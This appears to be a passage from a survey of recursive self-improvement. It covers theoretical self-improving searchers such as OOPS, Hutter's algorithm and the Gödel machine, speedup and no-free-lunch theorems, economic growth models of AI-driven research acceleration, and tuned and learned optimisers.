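Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, with the help of a third, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks, but a short program can generate it for any n. On an ordinary personal computer, OOPS could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks within a week, which Schmidhuber considered a reasonable time. He then had it start with an easier task, writing n ones followed by n twos. After about 0.3 days it had a program that did this for every n up to 30, and in less than three more days it found a general program for the Hanoi puzzle.

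The Hanoi program began with three instructions that made the earlier program's building blocks more likely to come up in the rest of the search. OOPS had thus found a better way of searching as well as a solution. Schmidhuber estimates that this made the search about 1,000 times faster, so training on the easier task gave a speedup of about ten bits (a factor of 2^10). Without those 0.3 days of training, the search for the Hanoi program would have taken more than seven years, so the training saved thousands of times as much time as it took.

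Much of the credit belongs to Schmidhuber, who chose the easier task and raised the starting probabilities of a few useful instructions. OOPS doesn't generate its own exercises, and solving a badly chosen series can take longer than solving the final problem alone.

The gains from reuse may also shrink as the store grows, because useful pieces get harder to find. Picking out one of 1,000 equally likely programs takes about ten bits, which would cancel a ten-bit saving from reusing it. Schmidhuber therefore expects much of what OOPS learns later to be about how to find and edit what it learned earlier.

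### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Universal search is little help when checking an answer is as hard as finding it. If someone proposes a product for two large tables of numbers, for example, the obvious check is to multiply the tables again. Hutter deals with such cases by looking for proofs about programs. His algorithm takes a precise specification of a problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and does three things at once:

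- It spends 10% of its time listing all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some program p always gives the right answer and takes no more than t(x) steps on input x.
- It spends another 10% working out these time limits for the input it has been given.
- It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, starting again each time in case a faster program has turned up.

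The doubling and restarting cost at most a factor of four, and dividing by the 80% share turns this into five. For every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (the time needed to work out t(x)) + c.

The numbers c and d depend on p but not on the input. On large enough inputs, the algorithm is therefore at most about five times slower than the fastest program that has a proof, provided the time limit is quick to compute. Nobody has to know that program or its proof beforehand.

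The drawback is that c and d can be enormous. The constant c covers the search for the proof, and Hutter's estimate for a proof of L bits is 40 × 2^(L+1) times a factor that grows as L². If the proof is 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters, c is more than 10^302 steps. The constant d doubles with each extra bit in the program and its time limit. Schmidhuber remarks that constants above 2^500 (about 10^150) make no sense within this universe.

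The proof search doesn't depend on the input, so an algorithm that solves the same kind of problem repeatedly needs to run it only once. c therefore counts only once, like M in the break-even formula. Even if the faster program saved 10^20 steps each time, it would need more than 10^282 uses to save as many steps as the search takes.

The computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that Hutter's algorithm would never accept a copy of itself from its list of programs. Accepting the copy would require a proof that the algorithm always gives the right answer, and that proof would also show that the algorithm's axioms never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove that about itself.

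### The Gödel machine

The proof search in Hutter's algorithm is fixed, so it stays slow. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that can rewrite all of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with an ordinary solver, a proof searcher and axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the time each instruction takes, whatever is known about the environment, and the program's initial code. They also define the program's utility, usually its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

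The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that making that rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite.

This comparison includes the time an improvement takes, because the machine's time is limited. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a lifetime of 100 years could spend ten of them building faster hardware. If its reward is proportional to the computing it does, and it earns nothing while building, the new hardware must be over 11% faster for the remaining 90 years to yield more than 100 years at the old speed. Hardware that is 20% faster would give the machine the equivalent of 108 years, so it should build it. With only 50 years left, the machine would get the equivalent of 48 from the same hardware, so it should keep what it has.

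If the machine keeps its old code, that code will go on looking for rewrites, so its utility includes whatever it would find later. Suppose that one more year of searching would turn up a design that doubles the speed but takes ten years to build. Waiting for it gives the equivalent of 179 years (one at the old speed, then 89 at double speed), while building the 20% design first and the better one afterwards gives only about 159. Building the 20% design now is therefore not better than carrying on, and if the machine's axioms are true, it can't prove otherwise. It keeps searching with the old code, even if it hasn't yet found the better design.

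The Gödel machine doesn't need Dietterich and Bennett's infinite tower of programs, because one inequality covers the solver, the improver and anything that might improve the improver. A rewrite may change the proof searcher, which affects every later rewrite, and the proof has to account for these effects.

Schmidhuber calls each such rewrite "globally optimal", meaning that, given the axioms, the utility function and the current proof searcher, making the rewrite now is better than waiting for the searcher to find another. The new program may still be far from the best possible one.

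The theorem also doesn't show that searching for the first proof was worthwhile. The machine's designer decides how it initially divides its time between solving the problem and searching for proofs. If it never finds a proof, it will do worse than a machine that spent all its time running the original solver. The initial proof search is a form of universal search, so it has the same kind of constant. If the shortest program that writes a suitable proof has l bits, the search may take 2^l times as long as that program.

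Some proofs may be easy, because the machine only has to show which utility is larger, not calculate either one exactly. Doubling the speed of a subroutine that it will use for as long as it runs is clearly worth a few seconds of rewriting. Schmidhuber also imagines a machine with an empty fridge at 8 pm, when the shops close at 8:30. It can prove that it should set out now without working out the best route.

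Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the Gödel machine has to ignore some rewrites that would help. It also has to ignore rewrites whose proofs are too long to find in the time it has, which is probably the more serious restriction in practice. Schmidhuber replies that if a rewrite's usefulness can't be proved, people can't do much about it either. But engineers often adopt changes because they did well in tests, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system, replaces proof with testing.

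### Problems with no fastest program

Some problems have a minimum running time that no rewriting of the solver can reduce. Levin (2020), in *Fundamentals of Computing*, gives the example of deciding whether a program stops within 2^n steps, where n is the combined length of the program and its input. Any method that always gives the right answer takes exponential time in the worst case.

Other problems have no floor of this kind. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that there is a yes-or-no question, which a computer can always answer, such that for any program that answers it in t steps, another takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of t. Where the first program takes 2^1000 steps, the second takes some multiple of 1,000. By the same rule, a third program is faster than the second, and so on without end. Levin adds that any computable function with no upper limit, however slowly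 it grows, can replace the logarithm.

An endless sequence of ever-faster programs is possible even though the number of steps on any one input can't keep falling for ever. Each new program has to be faster than the previous one only on large enough inputs, and the input size at which it overtakes can keep increasing.

Hutter notes that the sequence of faster and faster programs in Blum's theorem is not computable and that the programs get longer. The faster programs exist, but no improver can produce them all in turn, so the theorem does not make endless self-improvement possible. Hutter's algorithm avoids the theorem by considering only programs with proofs of correctness and speed.

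The theorem proves only that such problems exist. According to *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016), Blum's example depends on an artificial construction, and its authors knew of no unconditional result of this form about the running time of a natural class of problems. In one mathematical sense, almost all computable yes-or-no questions have Blum's property, but hardly any of them are questions anyone would ask.

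*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) contrasts Blum's theorem with Levin's result that a large class of problems, those with answers that are easy to check, do have an optimal program if constant factors are ignored. Universal search is such a program, so no program can beat it by more than a constant factor. That still leaves plenty of room for improvement, since ten bits of knowledge change the constant by a factor of a thousand.

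An engineer can't determine from either result whether a particular program can be made faster at a reasonable cost. The routing firm in the break-even example wanted to cut its computing bill by 30% on the routes its vans drive, so it doesn't matter to the firm whether a fastest program exists.

### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems about optimisers, which are methods that look for a good option by trying one after another. They proved that every optimiser does equally well on average over all possible problems, if effort is measured only by how many different options the optimiser tries.

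To see why, suppose there are three boxes, each of which either contains a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Whatever the order of opening, the first box opened contains a prize in four of the eight. In two more, the first prize is in the second box opened, and in one it is in the third. The last arrangement has no prizes. Choosing the second box based on what was in the first doesn't help, because the contents of one box give no information about the others.

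Now suppose someone knows that the box on the right always contains a prize, so only four arrangements are left. Opening that box first finds a prize at once, while leaving it until last means opening 1.75 boxes on average. The optimiser has improved because it uses a fact about the problem.

An optimiser that adjusts its own method is still an optimiser, so the theorems apply to it too. Neither an improver nor a person can produce optimisers that do better on average across all problems. This matters for problems like Dietterich and Bennett's perfect combination safe, where a wrong combination gives no clue to the right one.

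But the average weights every possible problem equally, including vast numbers that have no pattern. As Schmidhuber argues, the problems people work on are closely related and highly untypical, and almost all of computer science concentrates on a few kinds with regularities a program can exploit. Binary search, for example, is useful because people sort their lists. A delivery firm's routes on Tuesday look much like its routes on Monday, so a method that shortens the search on one day will probably help on the next.

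The theorems also leave out the cost of computing. If an engineer rewrites an optimiser to try the same options in the same order using half the electricity, the new version saves money on every problem, but it is no better than the original by the theorems' measure.

A better search method is therefore possible only if the problems resemble one another, and the resemblance has to last long enough for the method to reach its break-even point. If the problems change completely, a method tuned to the old ones may do worse than an untuned one.

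### A model in which self-improvement is fast

These results don't establish how quickly a self-improving program would get better. Wang (2018) studied this in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, using a simple model with a fixed, finite set of programs, one of which is the target. Each program generates other programs from the set with fixed probabilities. The process starts with some program, which generates another. If the new program has a better score, it replaces the old one and generates the next. Otherwise, the old program generates another.

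A program's score is the average number of steps the process would need to reach the target from there. It therefore measures how good a program is at leading to better programs, and the program's usefulness for any other task doesn't count. In Wang's example there are four programs, with program 1 as the target:

| Program | What it generates | Average steps to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target itself | 0 |
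| 2 | Program 1 (75%) or 3 (25%) | 1.33 |
| 3 | Each of the four (25%) | 2.67 |
| 4 | Program 2 (58%) or itself (42%) | 3.06 |

Program 3 picks at random and needs 2.67 steps on average to reach the target. It would need four if it had to keep going until it picked the target itself, but it can switch to program 2 on the way.

Wang then simulated sets of up to 2^20 (about a million) programs. The starting program picked blindly from the whole set, and each of the others could generate between 10 and 100 programs, chosen at random. The average number of steps to the target grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs. Each doubling of the set therefore added about the same number of steps, whereas a blind search would have taken twice as long. The process reached the target in all 100 runs with the largest set.

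The result depends above all on the score, and the logarithm describes only the search that takes place after the score has been calculated. Wang calculates the score by starting from the target and working outwards through the whole set, so someone has to know the answer before the search begins. Wang acknowledges that this takes longer than going through every program to find the best one. By Wang's formula, the calculation for a million programs takes about 80 million operations, compared with a million to look at each program once.

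The random links also help. With about 55 possible successors for each program, a chain of about four links can in principle connect most pairs in a set of a million. Real programs that modify themselves usually produce programs similar to themselves, and there may be no short chain from the first version to a much better one. In the model, generating and scoring a program also takes a single step however good the program is, so later improvements never take longer to test.

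A practical version would need an evaluator that can score a program without knowing the target or examining every other program. Wang suggests testing each program on design tasks with measurable results, but does not settle how well the process would work if those scores were noisy, biased or inconsistent.

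## Growth models: does each improvement make the next one easier?

Outside models like Wang's, later improvements usually take more work than earlier ones, because people find the easy ones first. Progress speeds up only if improvers get better faster than improvements get harder. Economists have equations for this balance, and several groups have recently applied them to AI, though the dispute behind the equations is much older.

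### Arguments for and against compounding

Good argued for an intelligence explosion on the grounds that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines. The argument assumes that each gain in intelligence helps the next designer more than the growing difficulty of design hinders it.

In *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky calls the missing quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is the thinking ability gained by using existing thinking ability to build faster computers or design better minds. He expects this return to be large, partly because earlier improvers could barely change themselves. Natural selection produced cats and people, but they hardly changed how natural selection works, and a scientist who invents a better method still has the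 same brain. An AI that could rewrite its whole design would have no such fixed part. Some people object that each equal step might take exponentially more effort. Yudkowsky answers that natural selection put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors and didn't need exponentially more time for each step towards the human brain. But this is a single case with no scale for measuring the steps, and he grants that such analogies support qualitative predictions at best.

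Hanson replied with a parody, *The Betterness Explosion*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. In it, someone discovers a general theory of "betterness", uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, improves the theory itself, and soon rules the world. Nobody fears this, because there is no reason to think such a theory exists. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is also a name for many separate abilities. Removing a handicap can improve them all at once, as when a drug wears off, but discoveries with such a broad effect are rare. Hanson therefore expects any one discovery to have only a small effect on general capability.

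Language models are a difficult case for Hanson's view. Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), point out that GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2, yet it could hold a conversation, write working code and translate. More computing power had improved many abilities at once. That was not a new theory, so Hanson may still be right about ideas. But an idea that makes training more efficient has much the same effect as extra computing power, and it can improve just as wide a range of abilities.

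The AI researcher François Chollet objects that an improver is only one part of a larger system. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes Chollet's summary of a 2017 essay, which holds that people's surroundings limit them more than their brains do, and that most human intelligence resides in civilisation. A cleverer machine would run into similar limits. In *François Chollet: Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, a clip from the AI Podcast, Chollet accepts that any problem-solving process can be sped up, but expects another part of the system to become the bottleneck. On his view, extra capability therefore has little effect on progress, or soon comes to have little effect.

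A computer scientist writing for Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, compared machine design with chess, in which extra computing brings diminishing returns. If the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, a machine that goes from 1,000 units of intelligence to a million improves only twice as fast as before. Growth is then barely more than linear, so there is no explosion even though each machine designs a better one, as Good said.

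### From a research equation to a feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It is often written as

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Ȧ is the speed at which A rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 62%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, doubling A raises Ȧ by 41%, but because A is now twice as large, its percentage growth rate falls by 29%.

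With a fixed staff, everything depends on the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A, which is the percentage by which Ȧ rises when A rises by 1%. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the later ones take:

| Elasticity | Months for successive doublings | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Self-sustaining acceleration |

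In the last row, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to only 41 months, which is what "intelligence explosion" means in these equations. Cunningham and colleagues report that the elasticity is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress takes ever more researchers.

AI adds a second way for A to affect Ȧ. Higher efficiency makes models more capable, more capable models add to research, and more research raises efficiency. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Adding that product to the direct effect in Jones's equation gives the total elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A, which must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

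To connect this to data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, the computing used for experiments and the computing used to run AI researchers into one quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when effort rises by 1%. In Jones's equation it equals λ/β. When progress is steady, the boost from growing effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so the return also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, and can be calculated without knowing λ or β separately.

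The older arguments differ in which of the three factors they address. Good and Yudkowsky expect a more capable AI to add a great deal of research effort, while Chollet expects bottlenecks to reduce that contribution. Hanson doubts that a discovery about algorithms will raise capability in all areas. The comparison with chess is mostly about the return to research.

### Where the threshold lies

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year, in line with a 2024 estimate. They assume that research effort also triples every year, because staff and computing have both grown about that fast. These assumptions give a return to research of 1.

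They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models' results on many benchmarks onto one scale. They put the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, which means each point must raise effort by at least about 15%, continuously compounded like the other percentages per point below.

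Linear gains on the ECI can still mean exponential growth in research effort, because the index's scale is arbitrary. If each point adds 15% to research effort, for example, a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in effort. This answers the common sceptical point that exponential improvements in hardware bring only linear gains, a finding that the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* takes from Thompson and colleagues. The ECI fits that pattern, gaining about the same number of points each time training compute doubles.

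Cunningham and colleagues estimate what a point adds at present by starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Studies at that time had found no clear uplift for engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and engineers at Anthropic have since reported a fourfold uplift. That works out to about 9% per point, well short of 15%. The 16-point gain and the fourfold uplift don't match exactly, because the survey that reported the uplift accompanied a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

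A 9% response gives the whole loop a strength of 0.56. Feedback below the threshold can still have a large effect. Suppose a laboratory permanently doubles its staff and computing. Without feedback, efficiency would eventually be twice what it would otherwise have been. With feedback, that doubling adds enough AI effort for another 0.56 of a doubling, which brings 0.32 more, and so on, for a total of 2.3 doublings. Further gains would still require more outside inputs, because each round of feedback adds less than the one before.

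The threshold depends heavily on how fast efficiency is growing, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list run from 1.5 to 10 times a year. If effort still triples every year, the calculation changes as follows:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Effort needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9% | 0.92 |
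| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

At sixfold growth the loop is just below the threshold, and at tenfold growth it is above it.

But if efficiency is growing faster than it used to, effort may be too. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose this compute grows 100-fold in a year and makes up 5% of research spending on average, while everything else triples. Effort then grows 3.6-fold, and the threshold at sixfold efficiency growth is 11% instead of 9%. If the share is 20%, effort grows sixfold, the return to research is back to 1, and the threshold is back to 15%. Faster progress may therefore reflect only larger inputs, including more AI, and not a higher return. Timing causes the opposite error, because efficiency takes a while to respond to a surge in effort, and until it does, the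 ratio of the growth rates understates the return.

The 9% figure is probably too high as well. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and they note that labour is only part of research effort. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. If a 1% gain in labour adds a third of 1% to effort, a fourfold uplift raises effort by only 59%, or 3% per point. The loop's strength is then 0.19, and it stays below 0.4 even if efficiency grows tenfold a year.

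However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If all the uplift came in the last eight points, the response over those points was 17% before the correction for labour's share and 6% after it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak now but getting stronger. Two of them, writing for METR, say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

### If AI did all the research

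Eth and Davidson consider what would happen once AI could do every task in AI research, with hardware held fixed. They expect it would soon be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which would immediately make progress much faster. But a one-off jump like this doesn't guarantee further acceleration.

Full automation simplifies the condition. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles too. The two responses in the threshold multiply to 1, so acceleration depends only on whether the return to research exceeds 1. Eth and Davidson argue that it probably does, because AI software has been improving faster than the research workforce has grown. They estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months, and add that new capabilities may have contributed even more than efficiency.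 Other researchers' central estimates of the return range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

They discuss two obstacles. Fixed hardware limits the number of experiments, and training each new model could take months. They answer that better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for experiments and training runs, so a laboratory could run more experiments and finish training sooner. But any efficiency gain used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the model. If efficiency doubles, a laboratory whose training runs took three months can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in six weeks. If it keeps choosing shorter runs, it will finish each round of improvement sooner but gain less capability per round.

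Even if the return exceeds 1, the acceleration may be brief. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore model the initial jump in speed and how much further software can improve on given hardware before reaching its limits.

### When people are the bottleneck

Jones's equation treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible, since no number of first-year students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Acceleration requires both the share of tasks that AI can do and the amount of work that each unit of computing yields on those tasks to rise fast enough.

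The tasks that only people can do limit research output. If AI handles half the tasks in unlimited quantity, people can spend all their time on the other half. When no task can make up for another, this at most doubles research output, and automating 90% of the tasks raises it at most tenfold. Tadepalli assumes that tasks can partly make up for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, which raises the limits to about six times and 370 times the original output.

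Automating more tasks isn't enough either, because the same computing power has to cover all of them. If a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers and its chips can do the work of another 1,000, it can't do more than 2,000 researchers' work unless its AI uses those chips more efficiently. This is true even if AI can perform every task.

Tadepalli compares growth in efficiency, about 2.5 times a year, with growth in research staff, about 2.4 times a year, and gets a return of 1.07. The share of tasks is harder to observe, so Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Given how task lengths are distributed in METR's test set, each doubling should automate about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of the trend that came from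 growth in computing, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks.

Both returns exceed 1, but the uncertainty is large. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, and puts more trust in the finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

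The figure of 3.45 depends on the assumption that task length is what makes research hard to automate. If AI fails at choosing which experiment to run, a decision that may take a person ten minutes, a longer time horizon won't help much. The model also omits the computing power needed for experiments and training.

Tadepalli's result is compatible with the lower figure from Cunningham and colleagues, whose calibration measures the feedback now, while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli's conditions describe where growth ends up after AI has taken over nearly all of that work. The feedback could be below the threshold today and near or above it later.

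### Computing power and data

AI researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether research labour can replace computing power. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period in which computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If a company can easily substitute between computing and labour, it should respond by using far more computing per employee.

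In their first model, progress depends on labour and raw computing power. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which means that labour and computing replace each other easily, and many more AI researchers could make up for a fixed number of chips. In their second model, progress depends on labour and the number of experiments close in size to the latest models. These experiments become more expensive as models grow. The estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers without extra experiments would produce no additional progress.

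We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This matters most in the second model, where it means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. If the true ratio was constant, getting its value wrong would do little harm, because a constant factor drops out of the calculation, but a ratio that drifted over the decade could distort both estimates.

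If labour and computing can't replace each other and computing power is fixed, progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. Progress might still accelerate for a while before computing runs short. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI as saying that the length of this period depends on how strongly the two inputs complement each other, and that it knows of no good estimate.

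A lack of training compute could also weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version, each new algorithm works only on a larger computer than the last, so capability would stop rising if hardware were fixed, however many algorithms AI discovered. But this pattern may reflect what researchers were looking for. Laboratories that expected more chips every year had little reason to seek algorithms that make the best use of a fixed number. An AI research team without new chips would have a strong reason to look for such algorithms, but nobody knows how many exist.

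People also disagree about how much algorithmic progress comes from better data. One view in the literature that Cunningham and colleagues review is that most of it does. A laboratory can gain from filtering bad text out of a training set only once, but AI could keep generating new practice tasks for models. Another view is that most improvements let models learn more from the same data, in which case data should not become a bottleneck.

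### Spurts and narrow acceleration

AI may speed up some parts of building a model and not others. Suppose training consists of two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it 100 times cheaper cuts the total by 49.5%. Progress may accelerate at first, but the total cost can never fall by more than half unless AI also improves the other process.

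Some improvements have a limit. If the low-level code that runs a model uses half of a chip's capacity, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary period of faster progress a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it can check results cheaply, such as in making models run faster, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test. A laboratory could therefore meet the threshold for some months while it works on the easy improvements, then fall below it.

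Acceleration can also be limited to the capabilities that help with AI research, since the loop needs only those. A model might keep getting better at optimising code without becoming much better at managing a hospital or negotiating a contract. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which feeds back into algorithms, from broad capability, which determines the effect on the wider economy. Only narrow capability appears in the condition for accelerating efficiency. Broad capability accelerates too only if its gains from better algorithms do not shrink too quickly as the algorithms improve.

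This puts part of Hanson's objection into the model, since improving one set of abilities need not improve the rest. But if the narrow set includes everything AI research requires, efficiency can still accelerate without a general theory of intelligence. Mathematics and software would probably benefit early, because computers can check the results. An AI trying only to raise benchmark scores might also discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, which would help in other fields where data are scarce.

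### The loop through revenue

In models where hardware isn't fixed, more capable AI also earns more money, which pays for chips, data and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues add this revenue loop to the research loop. If the research loop has a strength of 0.56, the revenue loop has to add at least 0.44 for the total to reach 1. If the only extra spending is on training compute, and it rises in proportion to revenue, each ECI point would have to raise revenue by about 7%.

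Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year, but nobody has established how much of this growth comes from better models and how much from wider adoption of existing ones. Most of the money that laboratories spend comes from investors rather than customers, so investors' expectations can speed up the loop or break it. The loop also depends on physical infrastructure. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects. Acceleration through revenue would probably be slower than acceleration through software, but bottlenecks in computing power would hinder it less.

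### Delay

These models mostly assume that an improvement speeds up research immediately, but a laboratory first has to test it, train a new AI model with it and put that model to work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes this delay. It adapts epidemiology's reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Burtsev's version divides how much a small gain in capability boosts later research by how much the same gain makes research harder. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if this ratio is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

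Only the part of the boost that survives review, testing and deployment counts. Suppose a gain in capability could raise research productivity by 3% but also makes research 2% harder. The reproduction number is 1.5 if the whole boost survives and 0.75 if half of it does. A company could therefore cross the threshold of 1 by improving how it tests and adopts AI-written work, without a better model.

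In the basic model, adding researchers or chips speeds up the whole process but doesn't change the reproduction number. A laboratory can therefore progress quickly without amplifying its gains, or amplify them too slowly for anyone to notice.

The delay doesn't affect the threshold either, but it limits how fast growth can be above the threshold. However fast research becomes, the effects of an improvement can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a twelve-month cycle, they grow by at most 50% a year. Shortening the cycle to six months raises the limit to 125% a year.

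Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the length of the cycle rapidly approaches zero. In the table of doubling times, with an elasticity of 1.5, the seventh doubling takes six weeks and the tenth takes 16 days. A laboratory that needs two months to train and test a model would fall behind that pace after about six doublings, because it can't benefit from improvements it hasn't yet built into a model. Its progress could still be faster than exponential for a time, and after six doublings its algorithms would already be 64 times as efficient.

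The reproduction number can also fall as research advances. In one version of Burtsev's model, research gets harder as capability approaches the limit of what current methods allow. If the boost starts 50% above the threshold and stays constant, amplification ends a third of the way to the limit with the numbers Burtsev uses for this effect. Amplification could resume if someone found a new method with a higher limit.

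Laboratories also learn from one another through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose two similar laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, plus 0.4 from the other's work. Neither could sustain amplification alone, but together their reproduction number is 1.1. Measurements inside a single company could therefore miss a loop that runs through the whole industry.

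## Experiments with tuned and learned optimisers

Growth models depend on how much an improver gains and the resources needed to achieve that gain. People can measure both on a small scale. Computer scientists have used one optimisation method to improve another since the 1970s, at first to choose a few numerical settings and later to train whole optimisers.

### Tuning and selection

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. Its user has to decide how large the population should be and how often changes should occur. In the late 1970s, Robert Mercer and Jeffrey Sampson used a second genetic algorithm to choose these settings for the first. Scoring each candidate setting takes at least one complete run of the first algorithm. If the second algorithm tries 50 settings in each of 20 rounds, the first has to run at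 least 1,000 times, which is worthwhile only if the chosen setting will be reused on many problems.

Tuning looks for one setting that suits all the problems. In 1976, John Rice described the algorithm selection problem, in which a program uses each problem's features to pick a method for it. Suppose the delivery firm has two routing programs. One takes 10 seconds on city routes and 100 on rural ones, and the other takes the reverse. If half the routes are rural, either program alone averages 55 seconds. A selector that takes two seconds to examine a route and is right 80% of the time reduces the average to 30. But the firm could also run both programs side by side and stop when the first one finishes, which takes 20 seconds of computing per route. The selector has to be right on more than 91% of routes to use less.

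### How many sample problems are enough

A setting that did well on a few sample problems may have done so by chance. Suppose 100 settings each solve half of all problems, and someone tests every setting on ten problems. There is a 66% chance that at least one setting solves nine or more, though that setting will probably solve about five of the next ten.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of samples needed to rule this out. To be 95% sure that a single setting's score is within five percentage points of its true success rate, one needs 738 sample problems. If K settings are competing, and all K scores have to be that accurate at once, the number is

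n = ln(2K/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²).

This comes to about 1,660 problems for 100 settings and 3,500 for a million. The winner's true success rate is then within ten points of the best setting's, because the winner's measured rate may be up to five points too high and the best setting's up to five points too low. The number of problems grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings, but each setting must run on every problem, so 100 settings take about 166,000 runs. These are worst-case figures, and a user can avoid many of the runs by dropping poor settings early.

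Xu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *metaTextGrad*, give a similar bound for optimisers adapted to a task. Their proof treats the winning optimiser as if they had picked it before seeing the samples, so the bound doesn't depend on the number of candidates. Even if the bound holds, it is weak for samples as small as theirs. With 100 problems for choosing an optimiser and another 100 for testing it, the bound allows the chosen one to score 46 points below the best possible.

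These results all assume that the later problems come from the same source as the samples. If the delivery firm tunes its program on city routes and then starts delivering in the countryside, a larger sample of city routes won't help.

### How a learned optimiser works

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its error (the loss) is low. At each step, the computer works out a gradient for every weight, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. The simplest optimiser then applies the rule

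new weight = old weight − step size × gradient.

Adam, the most common choice for years, also uses earlier gradients and adjusts the step for each weight separately. People designed both rules, and users usually still have to find a good step size by trial and error.

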